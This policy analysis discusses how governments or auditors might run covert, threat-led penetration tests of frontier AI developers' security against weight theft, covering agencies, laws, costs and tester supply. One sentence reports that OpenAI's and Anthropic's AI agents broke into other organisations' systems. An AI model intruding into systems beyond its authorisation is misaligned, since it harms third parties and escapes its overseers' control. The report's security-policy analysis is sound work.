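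The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has more relevant experience. In 2023 its testers imitated a foreign state and spent five months inside a federal agency's network without the defenders noticing. CISA can also issue binding security directives, and a White House executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for new ones. However, these directives apply to civilian government agencies, not companies.

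The National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence service, knows the most about the attackers. Its AI Security Center already advises companies on protecting AI from foreign states. Under the same order, the NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to fall under the government's voluntary tests, but the order gives the NSA no power over a developer's own security. Tarnbrook might also lose foreign customers if they learned that a spy agency had a description of how to get into its servers.

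The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres are allowed to do little outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. The proposal concerns tests of models, but the same centres could supply managers for threat-led tests. Foreign customers might still object, since the Defense Department would choose the centres.

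The newest candidate is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders is building a system for developers to report breaches and hacks. The leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate "inadequate corrective action", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting.

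The Force is close to the intelligence agencies but also to enforcement agencies. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. The Justice Department has its own task force, which organises criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors there seem more interested in foreign spies and fraud than in developers with weak security. Tarnbrook would still have to consider that a finding might reach the prosecutors, and it might propose easier targets as a result.

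Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that he has cited finance as an example because regulators there developed risk models with the industry. He might therefore be receptive to a testing scheme like the one for banks, although Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation.

### Candidates in Britain and the EU

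Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same work as CAISI, with about eight times the budget. Hurel and colleagues note that it assessed thirty models between 2023 and 2025, and Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft has signed a testing agreement with it. The institute specialises in models, but the NCSC could supply the expertise in threat-led testing that it lacks. The NCSC already validates threat intelligence for government departments and helps choose the flags for telecoms operators.

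Together they would probably make the best testing team of any candidate, but neither can order a developer to take a test or fix anything. The NCSC is also part of GCHQ, so foreign developers might distrust it for the same reason they might distrust the NSA.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests dealt with the security of models, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. It covered physical and human threats, among others, so the AI Office is concerned with the theft of models as well as their behaviour. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*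 that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than they sounded.

OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of a Euronews report.

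The AI Office is therefore in roughly the same position as the Bank of England before CBEST. It has companies' own answers and no independent check on them. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the developer's model under Article 92 of the AI Act. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself and can restrict or recall a model in extreme cases. But Article 92 covers evaluations of a model, and it would be a stretch to read it as permission to attack the developer's offices and network.

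The AI Office would also have to find test managers, perhaps by borrowing some from the ECB, and ask national intelligence services to check the scenarios. The Office investigates companies and can fine them, so it would need to keep its testing team separate from the staff who do that work.

### Private auditors and an industry body

Private auditors could start soonest, but developers choose and pay them. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit evaluators' access or do without them. Banks also pay their own testers, but a regulator reads the drafts and attends the workshops.

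Developers could share lessons from their tests through the Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel, and Meserole wants governments to strengthen such channels rather than create new ones. But xAI is not a member, and the Forum has no public power to make a member replace an expensive system.

A self-regulatory organisation would be stronger. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders establish one for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, which can fine or expel them under the supervision of Clayton's former agency. The arrangement works because most brokers cannot do business with the public without joining. If AI developers could leave freely, one with a bad test result might resign.

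The table gives a rough assessment of all the candidates:

| Candidate | Power over developers | Skill in such tests | Intelligence | Confidentiality | Distance from enforcement | Developers' trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | None | Little | Through other agencies | Fair | Good | Fair |
| CISA | None | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Fair |
| NSA | None | Good | Very good | Good | Good | Doubtful |
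| Super Intelligence Force | Unclear | None yet | Very good | Unclear | Poor | Doubtful |
| AISI with the NCSC | None | Good | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| AI Office | Strong, but not for such tests | None yet | Poor | Unclear | Poor | Doubtful |
| Private auditors | None | Varies | Poor | Fair | Good | Good |
| Frontier Model Forum | None | Little | What members share | Fair | Good | Good |

No candidate is strong on every criterion. In the United States, CAISSI could manage the tests, with CISA's testers advising and the NSA checking the scenarios. It would first need a permanent head, more money and a law that let it or another agency require developers to fix the weaknesses found. Britain could probably run a voluntary pilot sooner, because AISI and the NCSC already have most of the skills and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

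### What present law demands

By December 2026 frontier developers were subject to several new laws and agreements, or soon would be. None of them appears to demand a covert attack on live systems:

| Law or agreement | Demands on security and outside checks | Could it require a covert live test? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Protect the riskiest models and their physical infrastructure against cyber-attack | Not expressly |
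| EU code of practice | State which attackers the defences should stop; check the defences, including through red teaming | No, but a test could help a developer comply |
| California's SB 53 | Publish how the company protects unreleased weights and uses outside assessors | No |
| California's SB 813 (bill, as introduced in 2025) | Let private bodies approved by the state certify developers that apply | Only as a certifier's condition |
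| California's AB 1405 (bill, as introduced in 2025) | Make AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety and security plans; report serious incidents | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits from 2028 | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |

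The European code of practice comes closest. Independent experts wrote it to help developers comply with the AI Act, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the act apply whether or not a developer signs. A signatory that says its defences should stop criminal groups could use a threat-led test as evidence that they do. The code does not require secrecy, so the signatory could also tell its defenders about the test beforehand.

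Article 93 of the AI Act offers another possible route. When the Commission is concerned about a serious risk from a model, the developer can offer to take measures against it, and the Commission can make that offer binding. Tarnbrook might promise a threat-led test every two years to avoid harsher action. The Commission could then enforce the promise without a general power to order such tests. Nobody seems to have tried this, and lawyers might dispute whether a test counts as a measure against a risk.

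California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their security practices, and the state can penalise a developer that does not follow its published plan. A company that promised regular threat-led tests would therefore have to carry them out, but it could promise something easier. The New York law puts a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks to undergo penetration tests. Its staff may therefore understand the banks' methods better than most AI officials do, but the law does not require them to order covert test attacks.

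Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit, but Lantern shows why an audit is not enough. An auditor could have confirmed that two people had to approve access to Tarnbrook's weights, a rule that worked during the test, but probably would not have borrowed a supplier's account to try to switch off the monitoring unnoticed. An audit can examine many more controls than a test, and an auditor can ask for the results of earlier tests. However, an audit doesn't show how the defenders behave when they think an attack is real.

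The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord's internal controls mainly cover what models can do and whether they break into other systems, rather than who might steal the models. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

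In December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A developer could use these arrangements to start a voluntary threat-led test within months. It would ask the auditor to confirm that the test was secret and realistic, and have the committee track the repairs. However, the government would not be involved, and the committee could let the company postpone a repair.

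The June executive order cannot be a basis for compulsory tests before release because, by its own terms, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval.

### What Britain or the EU could ask of an American company

Most frontier developers are American, but the AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers models that are not yet on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the act's definition excludes models used for research and development before release. According to Arab48, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

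A scheme that left out Tarnbrook's unreleased successor model would miss the biggest danger. The gap may be smaller in practice, because a test of the defences around the model Tarnbrook sells in Europe would also cover the successor if both are kept in the same store. A developer could evade such a test by moving unreleased models to a separate network, but that might improve security anyway.

The EU would need Tarnbrook's permission to send testers to California, because without it they could be breaking American law against hacking. If Tarnbrook refused, the EU could only penalise it. Tarnbrook would then have to choose between taking the test, paying the fines and withdrawing its models from Europe. If it withdrew, it would lose a large market and European companies would lose a leading model. The American government might also object to a foreign authority learning how to reach the weights.

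Britain has no comparable law for AI developers, but it could seek tests in other ways. The government could make a threat-led test a condition of buying AI for its departments. If the Treasury designated an AI company as a critical third party, financial regulators could examine the services it sells to banks. Neither route would give Britain the right to test everything that Tarnbrook does in California.

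### Would one country recognise another's test?

An EU arrangement lets a bank use one test in several countries. AI developers have no similar arrangement, so EU authorities would not automatically accept a test done for US authorities.

Suppose CAISSI oversees Lantern and issues an attestation that lists the functions in scope and any that the testers did not attack. The AI Office could accept it as evidence that Tarnbrook takes security seriously. But it might wonder whether officials close to the White House would order an expensive repair that delayed an American model, so it would want its own observer. The American government might not want a European official to know where the weights are.

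The Americans and Europeans could compromise by letting the observer attend only two meetings. At the first, the observer would comment on the scope before it became final. At the second, the observer would hear about the causes of the weaknesses and the planned repairs. Nobody would need to mention the location of a server at either meeting. This would protect the Europeans against a scope that left out a system they cared about, though they would have to trust the Americans on the details of the attack. A British observer might get more access because British and American intelligence services already share secrets.

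Recognition would also need common minimum rules on secrecy, the length of the attack and leg-ups. Government AI institutes from several countries formed a network in 2024, which could write these rules. Hurel and colleagues call for common terms and levels of access for outside evaluators of models, which would be a useful start. But the institutes have little experience of attacking companies, so they would need help from the central banks.

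### Should the state hold a map of a company's weaknesses?

An authority that reads the full test reports can do things that a company cannot do alone. It can check whether a repair closes the route the testers used. If three of five developers have the same weakness in a supplier's software, it can also warn the other two. The executive order of June 2026 set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate repairs to flawed software, so such a warning could lead to a repair without revealing which developers were vulnerable.

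However, governments also lose secrets. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office, including many records from background checks. An archive of every frontier developer's test reports would be an even more attractive target. The danger grows with the number of copies. If three countries each demanded a copy of a report, and each had an independent 5% chance of letting it leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 14%.

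The agency might also misuse the reports itself. An intelligence service could use a weakness to spy on a developer instead of asking the developer to fix it. Officials could threaten to disclose an embarrassing finding during a dispute over a government contract. An employee who left the agency for a rival developer would take some of the knowledge with them. Once Tarnbrook had given its report to Washington, it would find it harder to refuse the same request from a less friendly government in another country where it did business.

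These are good reasons not to build an archive, but they do not justify keeping the authority out. If only the developer knew its weaknesses, it could postpone repairs for years. If officials read the full reports only on the company's premises, as they do at banks, they would have no archive for anyone to steal. They would still need to record the supplier and the general type of flaw to spot shared weaknesses. Once a second test had shown that an attack route was closed, the company could destroy its detailed description.

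## Cost, frequency and proportion for a handful of companies

Any authority that took on these tests would have to decide which developers to test and how often. Both decisions depend partly on what a test costs, and published figures are scarce.

### What a test costs

DNB and the Bundesbank divide a bank's costs for a test into four parts: the threat intelligence provider's fee, the testers' fee, the bank's own staff time, and the repairs. They give no amount for any of these.

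The main official estimate comes from the European Commission, which in 2020, while preparing DORA, expected a test to cost €250,000 to €500,000, or 0.1% to 0.3% of a firm's technology budget. These figures appear in an annex to *Impact assessment / Digital Operational Resilience of Financial Services* (2020), an opinion by the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board. The range came from firms' answers to a public consultation and was not broken down into fees and staff time. The euro and percentage estimates agree only for firms with technology budgets between about €80 million and €500 million, so they are a poor guide for a small company. The Board, which checks the quality of such assessments, complained that the draft as a whole gave too little information to judge proportionality.

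Central banks also buy tests of their own systems, and their contracts offer a rough check on costs. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Tender for a Framework Agreement on the delivery of TIBER-DK related services* (2023) records an agreement to spend DKK 6 million (about €800,000) on intelligence and covert attacks over four years, but does not give the number of tests. If the money covered two tests, each would cost about €400,000, which is within the Commission's range, but a single test would cost well above it. Banca Nationala Romaniei's *Achizitie comuna/ Joint Procurement*, a notice about a joint purchase by Romania's central bank, the ECB and eight other authorities, gives no contract value.

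The Commission expected the authorities themselves to need only a "marginal increase" in staff. That was reasonable for central banks that already ran tests, but an authority for AI developers would have to hire its first test managers. It would also need people who understand foreign intelligence services, and they are expensive. The Central Bank of Ireland signed a €400,000 contract for one outside threat intelligence consultant to join its cyber resilience team (*Contract award notice*).

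### Counting the hours

Working time is easier to estimate than prices, because the European Commission sets minimum team sizes. Three testers working full time for twelve weeks do 36 person-weeks, and two intelligence specialists working for the typical four weeks do another eight. The total of 44 person-weeks is a minimum, because it leaves out work on the scope, the attack plan, the reports, the replay and the purple teaming. If the Commission's €250,000 to €500,000 paid only for these 44 person-weeks, each would cost about €5,700 to €11,400, which is plausible for specialists.

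The company's own staff may spend as much time on the test as the people it hires. On the ECB's estimates of weekly hours, a control team of four would work about 1,160 to 2,540 hours, or 29 to 64 person-weeks. The table applies these figures to six frontier developers, a number chosen only for illustration:

| | One test | Six developers, every three years | Six developers, every year |
|---|---|---|---|
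| Tests per year | | 2 | 6 |
| Testers and intelligence staff, at least | 44 person-weeks | 88 a year | 264 a year |
| Control teams | 29–64 person-weeks | 58–127 a year | 174–381 a year |
| Cost at the Commission's 2020 estimate | €250,000–500,000 | €0.5–1 million a year | €1.5–3 million a year |

The largest developers could easily afford these tests. In July 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for the year across all its businesses, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. At that rate, it spends enough to pay for a €500,000 test in less than two minutes. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, Reuters reported from an unnamed source. Six tests a year would cost about 0.005% of that. Any of these companies could pay even if imitating a state made each test ten times as expensive.

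Repairs could cost far more than the tests. Suppose Tarnbrook earns $10 billion a year from its models and a repair takes its service offline for a week. It would lose about $190 million, enough to pay for hundreds of tests. So a developer that complains about the price of testing is probably more worried about what the testers will find than about the price.

### How much changes between tests

A bank may run the same payment system for decades, so a test every three years can follow its progress. Frontier developers change much faster:

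- OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and several thousand two years later. Most of its staff would have arrived since a test in 2023.
- In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as "High" in hacking ability, and on 1 September it announced its first at the "Critical" level. The seven months in between are about half the sixty weeks that a bank's test can take.
- xAI bought the building for its second Memphis data centre in March 2025. By September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked the site as the largest AI data centre in operation. A test with a scope fixed in February 2025 would have left it out, and under a three-year rule the next test would not have been due until 2028.

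If tests were annual and each took sixty weeks, the next would begin eight weeks before the last one ended. Even a thirty-nine-week test would leave only thirteen weeks for repairs, and Oostkade needed nine months to introduce its password store. Testers who returned too early would mostly find the weaknesses they had already reported.

### Fixed dates, triggers and smaller tests

A fixed interval between tests is simple to enforce, and a company can't avoid a test by arguing that nothing important has changed. But the test dates don't depend on the risk. Tarnbrook might take its test in March and finish a much more dangerous model in June.

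An authority could instead base the timing of tests on a model's ability. The trigger should then be the developer's decision to start a training run that it expects to reach a certain level. If the authority waited until a finished model reached that level, the test would come too late, because a thief could already have been stealing late training snapshots for weeks. The developer could also delay the test by postponing the measurement of ability, which it usually does itself.

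A new site is a better trigger for a test. Before Tarnbrook moves any weights into a new data centre, testers could spend four weeks trying to steal a substitute file from it. The company could repair the site while it was still empty, when a mistake by the testers would do the least damage. This test would reveal little about the staff's habits, because few people would be working there yet. The blue team would also learn to expect testers at every new site, so the authority should sometimes send the testers several months later.

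Smaller, continuous tests can catch changes between larger ones. A tester might retry every repaired route once a month, since an engineer can reopen one by accident. Tarnbrook could also work openly with testers on one defence at a time, though this cannot replace covert tests. In its *Framework agreement on the delivery of purple teaming tests* (2026), Danmarks Nationalbank, the Danish central bank, estimated that it would spend DKK 31.6 million (about €4.2 million) on such open work over four years. That is five times the value of its 2023 agreement for covert tests, which suggests that the bank values open work, though it may simply be planning many more tests. The notice gives two maximum values, DKK 4 million and DKK 39.9 million, and only the larger is compatible with the estimate.

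The three approaches work best together. Four annual full tests of Tarnbrook would take at least 176 person-weeks. For the same effort, Tarnbrook could have two full tests in four years (88 person-weeks), four tests of new sites with three testers working four weeks on each (48), and 40 person-weeks of smaller checks. This would cover more of the changes and leave about a year between full tests for repairs. The authority should still be able to bring a full test forward, for example after a break-in.

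### Which developers to include

DORA selects most firms by size, then lets authorities add or exempt some. An AI scheme could start from thresholds already in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (ten trillion trillion). California's SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

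A revenue threshold is easy to check but would exclude a company that had not yet sold anything, however dangerous its model. Revenue is more useful for deciding which companies can afford to pay.

A threshold based on computing power is useful because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, as it did between 2012 and 2023, it would fall to an eighth in two years. A developer could then match a model that had needed 10²⁶ calculations with about 1.25 × 10²⁵, and a scheme with a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover the new model.

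A model's abilities are the measure closest to the danger, but the hardest to assess. An authority could use computing power to decide which models to examine, then use those models' abilities to decide which developers need a threat-led test. It would also need to be able to add a developer whose small, specialised model proved dangerous. A company that publishes all its weights could usually be exempt once they are public, although it might still have an unreleased model worth stealing.

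### A small developer with a dangerous model

Fernholt, a hypothetical company with forty employees, trains a model to design medicines and discovers that it is also very good at designing poisons. Three engineers look after the company's computers, which nobody monitors at night. A control team of four would take up a tenth of the staff, and there would be no blue team to test.

Fernholt should first find and delete every copy of the weights that it doesn't need. It should then keep the rest in one store, require two people to approve access, limit how much data can leave, and hire an outside company to monitor the network. An ordinary penetration test can check this work within weeks. If Fernholt can't make these changes quickly, it should take the model offline or move the weights to a better-protected host. Even with a lighter test, Fernholt's protection should be no weaker than a large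 company's, because a thief could do as much harm with its model.

Fernholt could then take a small covert test. DNB and the Bundesbank point out that firms can follow the steps of TIBER-EU in a smaller exercise, though this does not count as a TIBER test. A firm-led scheme like Britain's STAR-FS would be a suitable next stage, with a shorter attack and less work for the authority.

The largest developers could run firm-led tests between full tests, but these should not replace the full tests. If they did, Tarnbrook's head of research might succeed in keeping the researchers' storage out of scope. Any minimum list of assets that the authority publishes should therefore apply to firm-led tests too.

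### Finding enough testers

Banks already struggle to find qualified providers. The EU's supervisory authorities received 111 responses when they consulted on the detailed testing rules. Respondents mostly thought the requirements for testers and intelligence providers were too strict for such a small market.

When Danmarks Nationalbank, the Danish central bank, sought consultants, it had received three bids by its deadline in February 2023, and none fully met its conditions. The conditions included knowledge of Danish and a reference from an earlier TIBER test in the Danish financial sector. The bank then negotiated with the three bidders and signed with one supplier in April and the second only in November.

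Testing about eighty EU banking groups every three years takes at least 1,170 person-weeks a year. Testing six AI developers annually would add 264, a little over a fifth. Both figures assume the smallest teams the law allows, but developers need protection from attacks by states, which could require larger teams. If each developer's test used ten testers for twenty-four weeks, six tests a year would take nearly 1,500 person-weeks, more than the minimum for all the banks. Many of the testers would also need to understand AI data centres, and some would need security clearance. Developers could easily outbid banks for these testers or hire them permanently.

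An authority could make better use of the available testers by buying tests for several developers at once. In the joint purchase led by Banca Nationala a Romaniei, up to five approved suppliers can compete for each kind of work, so the participating central banks don't each have to search for suppliers from scratch. An authority could also pay promising testers to join a bank's test as extra team members before they test a developer.

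With so few suppliers, each testing company would learn the weaknesses of many developers. Suppose only three companies are qualified, each tests two of the six developers in the first round, and the developers change testers every time, as the Bank of England recommends. After three rounds, every testing company would have attacked all six developers, and a spy at any one testing company could learn how to break into all of them. A developer may be safer keeping the same testing company for two or three tests but changing some of the people.

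### Why six companies cannot be anonymous

The Bank of England can describe common weaknesses found in thirteen tests without revealing which firms were tested, because many more firms could have been among them. According to the ECB, sixteen countries had adopted TIBER by September 2024, and firms had taken more than 100 tests. Six developers would take fifty years to complete 100 tests if each were tested every three years, and almost seventeen years if each were tested annually.

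In such a small group, even a few details can identify a company. A finding about "a developer that designs its own chips" would point to one or two companies. Publishing numbers is also risky. If an authority reported that three of six developers had the same flaw in their monitoring software, an attacker could try all six and expect to succeed at half of them. If it reported that two had failed to notice the testers, each of those two would know that the other was one of five rivals.

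Publishing after the repairs are complete would be safer but would not hide the companies' identities. The authority could also combine the results with those of cloud providers and telecoms operators, though readers would then learn less about AI developers.

Developers could share more in private meetings like those Hielkema and Kleijmeer describe for Dutch banks. But AI developers compete more directly for a technical lead, and some might refuse to describe their defences to a rival. A test manager could instead warn each company separately about a weakness found elsewhere, without saying where.

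The authority would do better to publicly name the developers and publish very little about each. It could give the date of the last full test, the size of the testing team, the team's starting point, and whether the company completed its repairs on time. This would be of little use to an attacker, but the public could see if any of the six developers kept postponing its repairs.
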